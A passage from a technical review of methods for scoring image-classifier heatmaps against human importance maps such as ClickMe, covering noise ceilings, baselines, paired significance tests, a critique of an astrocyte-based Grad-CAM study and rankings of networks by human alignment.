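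*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore uses two ceilings, one for a typical rater compared with everyone else and a stricter one for an ideal model. *SCRIBE* (2026) calculates the ideal-model ceiling as $\sqrt{\rho_k}$, the expected correlation between a noise-free model and the average of $k$ people. The table applies both ceilings to ClickMe, starting from 0.58.

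| Players averaged per image | Average against another such average | One player against the average | Noise-free map against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 2.4 (the ClickMe mean) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Collecting more ratings per image raises the ceiling faster when people agree less. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe streets looked, the noise-free ceiling rose from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten.

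The last column is the best one to divide by. Suppose a heatmap correlates at 0.25 with single players' maps. It should correlate at about 0.32 with the average of ten players' maps, because averaging reduces noise. Dividing by the last column gives a score of 33% in both cases. Dividing by the second column lowers the score from 43% to 34%, even though the heatmap is unchanged and the human data have improved.

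Researchers who have only a split-half correlation $r$ can estimate the noise-free ceiling from it. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the usual formula, apart from a rule that sets negative estimates to zero, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

For $r = 0.66$, this is 0.89.

Heatmaps can also be noisy, since two SmoothGrad runs on the same image give slightly different maps. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for noise in both the human and model maps by using the square root of human reliability times model reliability as the ceiling. If two SmoothGrad runs correlated at 0.90, the ceiling against a single player's map would drop from 0.76 to $\sqrt{0.58\times0.90} = 0.72$.

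### The shuffled baseline

The shuffled baseline of 0.18 is 31% of the 0.58 ceiling. It is also an average over 10,000 pairs of maps. The heatmaps of a network that scores 31% of the ceiling may therefore reflect nothing specific to each photograph. One of Linsley and colleagues' control networks, a ResNet-50 trained to make its internal activity resemble ClickMe maps, scored 31.18%.

Comparing a score with this baseline removes the effect of shared habits, similar painted areas and blurring. But 0.18 is the floor for human maps, and a heatmap method has its own tendencies. A better floor for the method is its average score when each heatmap is compared with the human map of a different image. *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018) uses a similar check for gaze data, a "permutation control" that predicts one image's fixations from another's, five times per image.

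Random pairing does not control for patterns typical of a category. If most husky photographs show the face in the upper half, a heatmap that always marks the upper half for huskies will beat the shuffled baseline without locating the face in any particular photograph. Pairing each husky photograph with another husky photograph would also control for this.

### The centre baseline

Fel and colleagues used one average ClickMe map as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of their 84 networks agreed with the human maps better than this single map did.

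The centre baseline is harder to beat than the shuffled one because averaging thousands of maps removes what is peculiar to each one and leaves only the shared pattern. The square-root rule for a noise-free map also applies here. If maps of different images correlate at 0.18, their overall average should correlate with a single map at about $\sqrt{0.18} = 0.42$, which is 73% of the 0.58 ceiling.

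By this estimate, only the network trained on ClickMe maps in Linsley and colleagues' 2019 results would beat the average map. Their table does not include a centre baseline, but converting its percentages back to correlations gives 0.51 for that network, 0.37 for each of two networks with attention modules, and 0.25 for the plain ResNet-50.

The estimate also conflicts with the 2022 result. There, 42 of the 84 networks beat the baseline, and the best network had a raw correlation of about 0.25, so the baseline must have scored below 0.25. The two papers probably prepared their maps differently, so it isn't safe to compare one paper's scores with the other's baseline. Anyone who has the maps can compute a centre baseline in a few lines of code by averaging the maps of the other images, excluding the one being scored.

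Christian and colleagues show how much the centre can matter. When people described a scene, the average gaze map from the other images reached 94% of the agreement between two people, while the best of the four trained models reached 89%. The researchers then computed a partial correlation, which measures how far the heatmap $s$ and the human map $h$ agree beyond what the centre map $c$ predicts:

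$$r_{hs\cdot c} = \frac{r_{hs}-r_{hc}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hc}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}$$

They recomputed the human ceiling the same way. The leading model's score fell from 89% to 54% and the runner-up's from 83% to 63%, so the two swapped places. The score of an older saliency program, which marks regions unlike the rest of the picture, fell from 92% to 21%.

Another approach is to leave the maps unchanged and subtract the centre map's score from theirs. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) does this for models that predict gaze, and also reports shuffled AUC.

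These corrections can remove deserved credit. ImageNet's objects are often in the middle of the picture, so a network that relies on a husky there would lose credit, and so would a heatmap that correctly shows this. We would report the raw and corrected scores together, because the gap between them shows how much of the agreement a fixed map could have produced.

### Converting published scores

Linsley and colleagues gave their plain ResNet-50 a score of 43.61%, while Fel and colleagues gave DenseNet121, their best-matching network, 38%. Multiplying each score by its study's human ceiling gives almost identical raw correlations ($0.4361 \times 0.58 = 0.253$ and $0.38 \times 0.66 = 0.251$).

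| | ResNet-50 (2019) | DenseNet121 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 43.61% | 38% |
| Ceiling used | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Raw correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the noise-free ceiling | 33% | 28% |
| Share of explainable variance | 11% | 8% |
| Map from the network | Strength of activity inside the network | Gradient map |
| Human target | Apparently single players' maps | Average over players |

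Even the raw figures don't show that the two networks are equally human-like, because the network maps are of different kinds, the human targets contain different amounts of noise, and the images come from different sets. The choice of images affects both the score and the ceiling, since some photographs have one obvious feature that everyone paints and others don't.

Blur is another reason to keep such scores out of a shared table. When Christian and colleagues blurred their models' maps but left the human maps and the ceiling unchanged, every model's score rose by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points.

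Citing the same protocol is not enough either. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows the 2022 procedure on ClickMe, but its classifier reads a compressed code instead of pixels. Its heatmaps therefore measure sensitivity to changes in that code, unlike the 2022 gradient maps.

The percentage that Linsley and colleagues call the "fraction of human ClickMe map variability" explained is not a fraction of variance. One map explains a share of another's variance equal to the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variance in the ranks. Some of the remaining variance is individual noise that no heatmap could explain. For a single player's map, the explainable share is the reliability itself, 0.58. The ResNet-50 explains $0.253^2/0.58 = 11\%$ of the explainable variance, about a quarter of the published 43.61%. For the network trained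 on ClickMe maps, the published 88.56% becomes 45%.

### Testing a difference

Each image should contribute one score. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical after blurring and enlargement, so a p-value that treats them as independent will be far too small. Christian and colleagues average the scores after a Fisher transformation, $z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which reduces the skew in the sampling distribution of correlations near −1 or 1. It makes little difference for correlations around 0.25.

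Linsley and colleagues used an unusual test against the floor. Their p-value is the proportion of images on which the network scored below the floor of 0.18. This proportion reflects how much scores vary across images, and adding more images would not shrink it. For a network that averages 0.37, a p-value below 0.01 would require a standard deviation across images of about 0.08 or less, if the scores are roughly normal. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.23 for Grad-CAM on ClickMe images, so the published significance asterisks may come from a different calculation.

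To compare two heatmap methods, researchers should run both on the same images and test the differences. The sign-flip test, which both Christian and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues used, works as follows:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each image, and average the differences.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the two methods' labels had been swapped on that image, and average again.
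3. Repeat step 2 about 10,000 times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Pairing the methods' scores by image matters because some images are hard for every method. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.23 across 3,000 images, and one method scores 0.01 higher on average. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the gap of 0.01 ± 0.012, which includes zero. If the methods' scores correlate at 0.95 across images, the paired interval is 0.01 ± 0.003. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which is unpaired, although both of their networks saw the same images.

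With thousands of images, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a report also needs an effect size. Cohen's $d_z$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In this example it is 0.14, so if the differences are normally distributed, the better method scores higher on only about 55% of images. For comparison, the gaps between Christian and colleagues' two kinds of text-writing component ranged from 0.70 to 1.18.

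Those effect sizes were computed over images. When the same researchers computed them over participants as a check, they found values as high as 6.96, because each participant's score is an average over many images and so varies much less. Effect sizes computed over different units can't be compared.

The bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the average difference. Each round draws the same number of images with replacement and recomputes the average difference, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results from several thousand rounds. It reflects the variation from which images were in the sample, but including the variation from which players painted them would require resampling players too.

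To check where an improvement comes from, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) correlates the gain on each image with how well people agreed about that image. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the new method helps mainly on easy images with one obvious focus. The paper also divides each gain by the room left for improvement, $1 - r$. For ClickMe, the noise-free ceiling would be a better upper limit than 1, since no method can be expected to reach 1 against noisy maps.

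### Several metrics and many settings

A researcher who tests three metrics has three chances of a false positive. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. P-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040 become 0.036, 0.060 and 0.060, so only the first stays under 0.05. The correction should cover every metric the researcher tried, including any left out of the paper.

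Choosing settings creates a similar problem. If 100 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.5 standard errors too high. For 200 images with a standard deviation of 0.23, that is a false gain of 0.04. The inflation is smaller when settings produce similar heatmaps, as real ones usually do.

The remedy is to choose the map or settings on one set of images and report the score on another. Christian and colleagues did this to choose among their transformers' 32 attention maps. They divided their 200 images into five groups, picked the best map on four groups and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The same map scored best every time, and choosing on all the images would have inflated the correlation by no more than 0.003. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues don't describe any held-out images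 for their astrocyte settings.

ClickMe's separate validation and test sets suit this purpose, as long as no photograph is in both. The older method in a comparison should get the same search over its layer, blur and other settings as the new one. Otherwise, the new method may score higher only because someone tuned it.

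## Comparing heatmap methods on one model

In the astrocyte study, Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on one vision transformer, before and after adding the artificial units. They used public ImageNet weights, so they didn't need to train anything. Their 2,982 images came from ClickMe's validation set, with three for nearly every ImageNet category.

### What the astrocytes do

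Biological astrocytes act more slowly than neurons, so the artificial ones adjust signals over several rounds. They work on a single linear layer at the end of the transformer's first attention step. Each of the layer's outputs has its own astrocyte, which works as follows:

1. Compute the output for the class token and compare it with a threshold $\phi$.
2. Add 1 to a counter if the output reaches the threshold, and subtract 1 if it doesn't. The counter stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.
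3. If the counter is at $\tau$, multiply the weights behind this output by $\alpha$, which is at least 1. If it is at $-\tau$, multiply them by $\beta$, which is between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat these steps $k$ times, then rescale the layer's outputs to their original average size and pass them on.

One setting in the final results was $k=4$, $\tau=3$, $\phi=-0.5$, $\alpha=1.25$ and $\beta=0.05$. With these values, an output of 0.3 passes the threshold every time. Its counter reaches 3 in the third round and stays there, so its weights are multiplied by 1.25 twice, a total factor of 1.56. An output of −0.8 fails the threshold three times, and its weights shrink to a twentieth. The output is then about −0.04 (ignoring the layer's constant term), which passes the threshold, so the damping stops.

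Five of the six final settings used by Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues have a threshold of −0.5. At that threshold, an output near zero counts as active and grows, while a strongly negative output shrinks, although it may carry as much information as a strongly positive one. This doesn't quite match their description of the effect as accentuating content that causes strong activations and suppressing content that causes weak ones. The multipliers are also the same for every patch, because only the class token sets them. So the layer can change the balance between features, but it can't directly favour the patches that show the husky over those that show snow.

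### The scores

The table gives the mean similarity to the ClickMe maps, with the median in brackets.

| Heatmap | Metric | Original transformer | With astrocytes | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Spearman | 0.370 (0.401) | 0.378 (0.401) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Grad-CAM | Dice | 0.228 (0.220) | 0.231 (0.224) | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Grad-CAM | SSIM | 0.262 (0.225) | 0.436 (0.432) | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁹⁰ |
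| Grad-CAM++ | Spearman | 0.134 (0.148) | 0.186 (0.200) | 9.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Grad-CAM++ | Dice | 0.143 (0.128) | 0.154 (0.142) | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Grad-CAM++ | SSIM | 0.271 (0.183) | 0.334 (0.303) | 4.2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Every mean rose, and the researchers conclude that astrocytes bring heatmaps closer to human perception for both methods and all three metrics. For Grad-CAM, though, nearly all the gain is in SSIM.

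Grad-CAM++ started with a much lower rank correlation and gained more. The standard deviation of its scores also fell, from 0.311 to 0.268. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the original Grad-CAM++ heatmaps correlated negatively with the human map on about a third of the images, and the modified ones on about a quarter. By the same estimate, Grad-CAM heatmaps on the original network correlated negatively on about 6%. Some of the improvement in Grad-CAM++ may therefore come from correcting heatmaps that were close to inverted.

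The two Grad-CAM++ means, 0.134 and 0.186, lie on either side of the published shuffled baseline of 0.18. If that baseline applies here, the heatmaps match the human map of their own image about as well as a human map of an unrelated picture would. It may not apply, because Linsley and colleagues blurred the maps they used to compute it, and the astrocyte paper doesn't report whether its human maps were blurred. Maps prepared differently could give a lower baseline, and then Grad-CAM++ would still carry some information about each image. A shuffled baseline computed from the heatmaps themselves would show whether it does.

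### Six settings, six networks

The researchers tried 405 combinations of astrocyte settings, using three values each of $k$, $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and five of $\phi$. For each heatmap method and metric, they kept the highest-scoring combination. They do not mention held-out images.

All six winning combinations are different, so each row of the table describes a different modified network. The study doesn't show that any one combination improves all three metrics. The listed values of $\alpha$ include 1.2, but three of the winners have 1.25, which is a small inconsistency. Five of the winners use the lowest threshold searched, so better settings may lie outside the search range.

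Searching over 405 settings could have inflated the gains. If the settings were all equally good and independent, the best would score about three standard errors too high. With the standard errors of an unpaired comparison, this inflation is about 0.02 for Grad-CAM++ in rank correlation and 0.01 for Grad-CAM in SSIM, far less than the observed gains of 0.052 and 0.174. For Grad-CAM's rank correlation and Dice score, the estimated inflation is 0.018 and 0.008, both larger than the observed gains.

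The highest mean rank correlation the researchers found for Grad-CAM in the search was 0.378. If they used the same images throughout, the network that raised SSIM by 0.174 raised mean rank correlation by at most 0.008. It made the heatmaps look much more like ClickMe maps but, on average, hardly improved the order in which they rank locations.

A darker background could produce this result, because SSIM heavily rewards exact black. Turning 18% of the picture from very dark grey to black, in places where the human map is also black, would be enough to produce the whole gain. This fits the researchers' observation that the modified heatmaps highlight the background less. A cleaner background may help a person reading the heatmap, but setting low values to zero in an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap might achieve the same thing.

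### The p-values don't fit one test

Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues name a one-tailed Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is unpaired. For Grad-CAM's rank correlation, the standard deviations are 0.233 and 0.231, so the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.233^2+0.231^2}{2982}} \approx 0.006$$

The gain of 0.008 is only 1.3 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The published p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 5.5 standard errors. A rank-sum test compares ranks instead of means, but it should give a similar answer when the distributions have similar shapes. The table repeats the calculation for all six rows.

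| Heatmap and metric | Gain | Gain in unpaired standard errors | Standard errors implied by the published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Spearman | 0.008 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM, Dice | 0.003 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM, SSIM | 0.174 | 37 | 36 |
| Grad-CAM++, Spearman | 0.052 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM++, Dice | 0.011 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Grad-CAM++, SSIM | 0.063 | 10.4 | 10.9 |

No single test easily accounts for all six p-values. An unpaired test fits four rows reasonably well, but not Grad-CAM's Spearman and Dice rows. The researchers may have used the signed-rank test, a paired test also named after Wilcoxon. That would explain Grad-CAM's Spearman p-value if the two networks' scores correlated at about 0.94 across images, which is plausible. But it would also require their Grad-CAM++ Spearman scores to be almost uncorrelated, which would be surprising for two versions of one network on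 the same images.

If the test was unpaired, Grad-CAM's gains in rank correlation and Dice could be due to chance, even before accounting for the search. If it was paired, the gain in rank correlation is probably real but tiny. Assuming normally distributed differences, the modified network would score higher on about 54% of images, and selection could still account for about half of the gain. Neither case supports the claim that astrocytes noticeably improve which regions Grad-CAM highlights on this transformer. The SSIM gains and the rise in Grad-CAM++'s rank correlation are too large to be due to chance under either test.

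### Which network does the heatmap explain?

The astrocyte layer is meant only for explanation, so the original network $f$ makes the prediction and a modified network $f'$ produces the heatmap. Strictly speaking, the heatmap explains the class score of $f'$, which plays no part in the prediction.

Running $f'$ could be read more generously as one step in a new heatmap method for $f$. SmoothGrad also computes gradients on inputs that the network never had to classify, because their average is supposed to be informative about the original image. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues present their work in much this way, as a training-free addition that improves existing methods. This is fine in principle, but the resulting heatmap has to describe $f$, and similarity to ClickMe maps can't show that it does.

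The paper doesn't report which class the heatmaps explain or how often the two networks predict the same class. If the software explained each network's highest-scoring class, the two heatmaps for one photograph could concern different classes. The astrocytes might then appear to improve an explanation only because they changed the class being explained.

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* describes an older case of heatmaps from an altered network. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, requires replacing a network's fully connected layers with one new layer. The Clicktionary researchers trained this layer for 100 passes over 150,000 images and kept the weights whose maps correlated best with the human maps. Even after this selection, the CAM maps were uncorrelated with the human maps from either Clicktionary experiment. The altered network was itself a classifier,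 however, so its heatmaps at least explained its own predictions.

Several inexpensive controls would test the authors' interpretation of the astrocyte results.

| Control | Result that would support the astrocytes |
|---|---|
| Choose one setting on some images and score it on others | All three metrics improve on the new images |
| Give both heatmaps of each image the same distribution of values | Most of the SSIM gain remains |
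| Tune plain Grad-CAM's layer, blur and background cut-off just as thoroughly | The astrocyte heatmaps still score higher |
| Shuffle the astrocytes' multipliers among the layer's outputs | The gain disappears |
| Compare the two networks' predicted classes | They nearly always agree |
| Hide the highlighted regions from the original network | Its score falls more than with plain Grad-CAM |

Shuffling the multipliers would show whether the astrocyte rule matters or whether any disturbance of that layer would have the same effect. Only the last control tests whether the heatmap explains the original network.

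### Comparisons with other heatmap methods

*Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024) also found much lower human agreement for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM. The study compared seven methods with the eye movements of people who viewed photographs freely. Its metric, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales a heatmap to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where people looked, so chance is about 0. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.037.

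Panda and colleagues don't say which network produced these gaze scores. Their other tests used a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, but they tested Grad-CAM++ only on the ResNet and two of the other methods only on the transformer. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ placed almost the same share of their total heatmap value on the object (48.7% and 47.4%). A large gap in gaze scores would be easier to explain if both heatmaps came from the transformer, where the assumptions behind Grad-CAM++ fail.

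Panda and colleagues' own method, FovEx, scored highest at 0.716. It searches for a sequence of points where sharpening a blurred image most helps the network recognise the class, then places a smooth blob at each point to build the heatmap. Its heatmaps therefore resemble gaze maps by construction. On the transformer, FovEx best preserved the network's confidence when only the highlighted regions remained visible. But when the researchers deleted those regions, the network's confidence fell less than with any other method except a random heatmap.

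Few studies compare several heatmap methods on ClickMe itself. Recent work has used it mainly to compare models, as in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, while *There is More to Attention* compares transformer heatmaps with gaze and SALICON. One exception is from 2023. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, used 102 images from 17 categories and compared ClickMe maps with three kinds of heatmap:

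- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer.
- **Occlusion** slides a black square over the picture and records how far the network's confidence falls.
- **ProtoPNet** is a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned, and the researchers used its strongest match as a heatmap.

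LRP and Occlusion were used to explain the same ResNet-50, but ProtoPNet is a separate network built on a ResNet-50, so its results also reflect a difference between models. The rank correlations between LRP's heatmaps and the ClickMe maps were mostly positive but weak. Heatmaps from Occlusion and ProtoPNet often had no correlation with the ClickMe maps or a slightly negative one.

These correlations are hard to compare with other ClickMe scores because Dawoud and colleagues computed them on heatmaps with everything outside the most important regions set to zero. Two maps that each mark a different tenth of the picture would correlate at about −0.11. A slightly negative score may therefore mean only that the marked regions don't overlap, not that the heatmap reverses the human ranking of importance.

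The researchers also tested whether the heatmaps helped people recognise the pictures. Each round began with a nearly black image and revealed it in 15 steps over a minute, starting with the most important pixels. Participants typed the category with autocomplete and could try again after a wrong answer. Seventy-six people registered, and they completed 3,836 rounds in total.

| Map used to reveal the picture | Rounds with a correct answer | Average pixels shown | Images on which it needed the fewest pixels |
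|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 | 43 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 16 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 29 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 14 |

People did about as well with LRP as with ClickMe, even though the maps correlated only weakly. They gave the most correct answers with ProtoPNet, but it also showed them about 55% more pixels than ClickMe, so its lead may not reflect a better choice of regions. LRP matched ClickMe better than Occlusion did and led to more correct answers, but Occlusion needed fewer pixels on more of the images. Whether the method with the higher ClickMe score was more useful to people therefore depends on whether "useful" means more correct answers or fewer pixels.

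The typical shape of a method's heatmaps also affects how it compares with others. Karagoz and colleagues measured how scattered the heatmaps of 15 methods were and how much of their total value lay along the edges of the marked regions. Grad-CAM and its variants consistently produced compact regions, while those of some gradient-based methods were more scattered. Grad-CAM overlapped particularly well with bounding boxes, whereas the other methods they examined did better when the target was points or boundaries.

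The recommendation to match the metric to the heatmap's shape is sensible for describing a single method, but comparing methods would be unfair if each were scored with the metric that suits it best. A blurred ClickMe map is compact and smooth, like a Grad-CAM heatmap, so it probably favors Grad-CAM over an unsmoothed gradient map.

### Asking people to judge the heatmaps

Older studies asked people directly which heatmaps they preferred. In 2017, Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 250 ImageNet photographs to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. Each photograph came with a Grad-CAM and a Grad-CAM++ explanation of VGG16's prediction, and participants chose the explanation that best described the object or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

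Among people who expressed a preference, Grad-CAM++ won about two-thirds of the votes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this as evidence that it inspires more trust in the network. But participants judged how well the map described the object, which they could do without thinking about the network. The photographs also came from the five categories that VGG16 recognised best, so the study couldn't show whether either heatmap helps people notice when the network is wrong.

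The trust study and ClickMe used different networks and measured different things, which may explain why people preferred Grad-CAM++ despite its low ClickMe scores. A heatmap scores well on ClickMe if it ranks the most informative parts highest, whereas it did well in the trust study if it showed the object. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps stay bright over more of the object than Grad-CAM heatmaps do. In a test against bounding boxes, the two methods had almost equal overlap when every non-zero pixel counted (0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM), but 0.28 and 0.16 when only pixels above half the maximum counted.

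Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, had ten participants outline the important area in each of 100 ImageNet pictures. They then tested LIME, which divides a picture into irregular patches and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction. LIME's precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.58, so about 61% of what it highlighted lay outside the human regions, and it missed about 42% of what people had marked. Without a second method or a baseline, it is hard to say whether these scores are poor.

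Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) ran a larger version in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*. They scored Grad-CAM heatmaps of a VGG-19 network on 100 pictures of cats and dogs, each annotated by ten people. The score was 1 minus the average absolute difference between the heatmap and the human mask. They also scored the heatmaps against plain outlines of the animals, and asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 10 how well the AI was explaining the object.

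Scores against the two kinds of mask correlated at 0.896, so they mostly ranked the heatmaps similarly. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the ten-person masks and at 0.268 with those from the outlines. If both correlations use the same pictures, at least one of the published p-values must be wrong, because the larger correlation has the larger p-value (0.002 against less than 0.001). We calculated a t-value of about 4 using a standard test of the difference between the two correlations, so the advantage of the ten-person masks is unlikely to be chance. Their scores still explain only about 18% of the variance in the ratings.

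Part of the rest may come from the raters' biases. Mohseni and colleagues found that people rated LIME's heatmaps lower than Grad-CAM's for the same network and pictures. The relationship between ratings and measured error also differed between the two methods. The researchers suspect that people disliked LIME's blocky patches and preferred Grad-CAM's smooth ones. This is plausible, although the two methods may also make different kinds of mistakes.

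People were also more critical of heatmaps that missed part of the animal than of heatmaps that spilled onto the background. The same bias would help Grad-CAM++ when people choose the heatmap that best describes the object, because its heatmaps cover more of the object.

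## Comparing models, and training them to match people

Researchers can rank models by their ClickMe scores if they use the same heatmap method for each one. Fel and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2022. They found that, above a certain accuracy, networks that classified photographs better had heatmaps that matched human importance maps less closely.

### Eighty-four networks

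The researchers collected already trained ImageNet classifiers of every popular kind: 50 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, 6 with extra training data, 10 vision transformers, 6 networks that learned partly from unlabelled images, and 13 trained to withstand noise or adversarial attacks. (These counts add up to 85, but the stated total is 84.) They used plain gradient maps because the same formula works for every network and there is no layer to choose. For each ImageNet validation image with ClickMe data, they averaged the players' maps, computed the Spearman correlation between that average and the network's gradient map, and divided the result by the human ceiling of 0.66.

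DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, agreed most with the human maps, scoring 38%. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network in the set, with 85.8% of images correct, but scored only 22%. BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged, also scored 22%, with an accuracy of 63.0%, so low accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement. The trade-off that Fel and colleagues describe applies to the highest agreement reached at a given accuracy, which falls once accuracy passes DenseNet121's.

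The raw correlation with human maps falls from about 0.25 for DenseNet121 to 0.15 for ConvNeXt. Both values are low, and half of the networks failed to beat the centre baseline, which is one fixed map. Much of the ranking therefore compares networks that agree with people less than that map does.

The trade-off remained when the researchers shrank all the maps by a factor of 4 or 16. It also appeared with the 200 Clicktionary images. Across networks, the ClickMe and Clicktionary scores correlated at 0.77, so the result doesn't depend on ClickMe's artificial partner. But both tests used gradient maps, so any fault in those maps would affect both.

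### Revealing the important pixels

A person and a network can rely on the same part of a picture but use it differently. The person might recognise a husky from its eyes alone, while the network might recognise it only when the eyes, ears and muzzle are all visible. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people and networks pictures in which only part of the important region was visible.

The experiment used the Clicktionary images, which cover five animal categories (such as border collie and bald eagle) and five vehicle categories (such as school bus and airliner). As in the ClickMe masking experiment, people had to decide at a glance whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. But here the photographs were grey, and the visible region covered between 1% and 100% of the area that the Clicktionary map marked as important.

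The 199 participants saw each photograph only once, at one random level. Networks received the same photographs, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if its top category out of 1,000 was an animal. Hurried people make mistakes even on complete photographs, so the researchers divided each observer's accuracy by its accuracy on complete ones. They then compared how fast accuracy rose as more of the important region appeared.

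More accurate networks again tended to match people less well. A standard vision transformer, for example, needed to see more of the important region than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. Odd gradients can't have caused this result, because the experiment doesn't use heatmaps of the network.

Testing networks on a grey patch surrounded by noise has a different weakness. Networks that learned from whole colour photographs may fail because the picture is unfamiliar, even if they normally use the same features as people. BagNet33 matched the human curve best, although, unlike people, it has no access to the overall shape of an object. A similar curve therefore doesn't show that a network recognises things the way people do.

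The reveal scores were also only loosely related to the map scores. Across the ordinary networks, they correlated at 0.51 with the ClickMe scores and at 0.21 with the Clicktionary scores. With 84 networks, the second correlation is just short of significant ($p \approx 0.055$ by our calculation). We would have expected it to be higher than the first, because the reveal experiment used the Clicktionary images and maps.

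### The 2025 comparison

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* repeats the ranking with hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library of image models. It measures accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet that accepts any of the objects in a picture, and for which five people had spent a year providing a human score. By this measure, 111 of the networks were within the human range and 4 were above it. Agreement with ClickMe fell steeply among networks more accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that matched people best. (One figure caption calls the peak network a Wide ResNet-50, a version with more features per layer.)

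If that network captured half of the variance in the human maps, its correlation with them would be 0.71, higher than the 0.66 correlation between maps from two halves of the ClickMe players. The published figure of about 50% is probably a percentage of that 0.66 human ceiling, in which case the network's correlation would be about 0.33 and it would capture about 11% of the variance.

That still leaves a gap between 38% in 2022 and about 50% in 2025. One likely reason is that the later study used smoothed gradients. If a plain gradient map were the smoothed map plus unrelated noise, and that noise made up 42% of the plain map's variance, a score of 50% would fall to 38%.

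Smoothing doesn't easily explain why a different kind of network ranked first, though. Adversarial training already produces cleaner gradients, so smoothing should help ordinary networks more. The choice of networks probably matters too. None of the robust networks in the 2022 set scored above 38%, but the much larger TIMM set may have contained a better one. A fair test would score DenseNet121 and the robust ResNet-50 on the same images with both kinds of gradient map.

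Among networks less accurate than the one where agreement with the human maps peaked, agreement also depended significantly on the training data and training method, but these relationships disappeared among the more accurate networks. All the networks were classifiers tuned for ImageNet, so neither comparison covers chatbots that accept images.

### Classifying and generating in one network

Large comparisons can't isolate a cause, because newer networks differ from older ones in architecture, size, training data and training method all at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) instead varies one thing in one architecture. Ordinary classifiers learn only to tell categories apart, which is called discriminative training. A generative model learns which images are likely to occur. The researchers trained 11 versions of a network to do both, with the objective

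$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct classification, $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards giving high probability to real images, and $c$ keeps the two on a similar scale. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only classifying) to 1 (only generating) in steps of 0.1.

Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. On five other tests of human likeness, including judgements of gloss and of shape against texture, the best $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.8. The ClickMe curve uses two training runs per setting, so the exact peak is uncertain, but both extremes did worse.

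This is better evidence of a cause than a ranking of unrelated networks. But generative training also acts on the very quantity that the heatmap displays. The network assigns an image $x$ a probability $p(x)$ proportional to $\sum_y \exp(z_y(x))$, where $z_y$ is the score for class $y$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} = \sum_y p(y\,|\,x)\,\frac{\partial z_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

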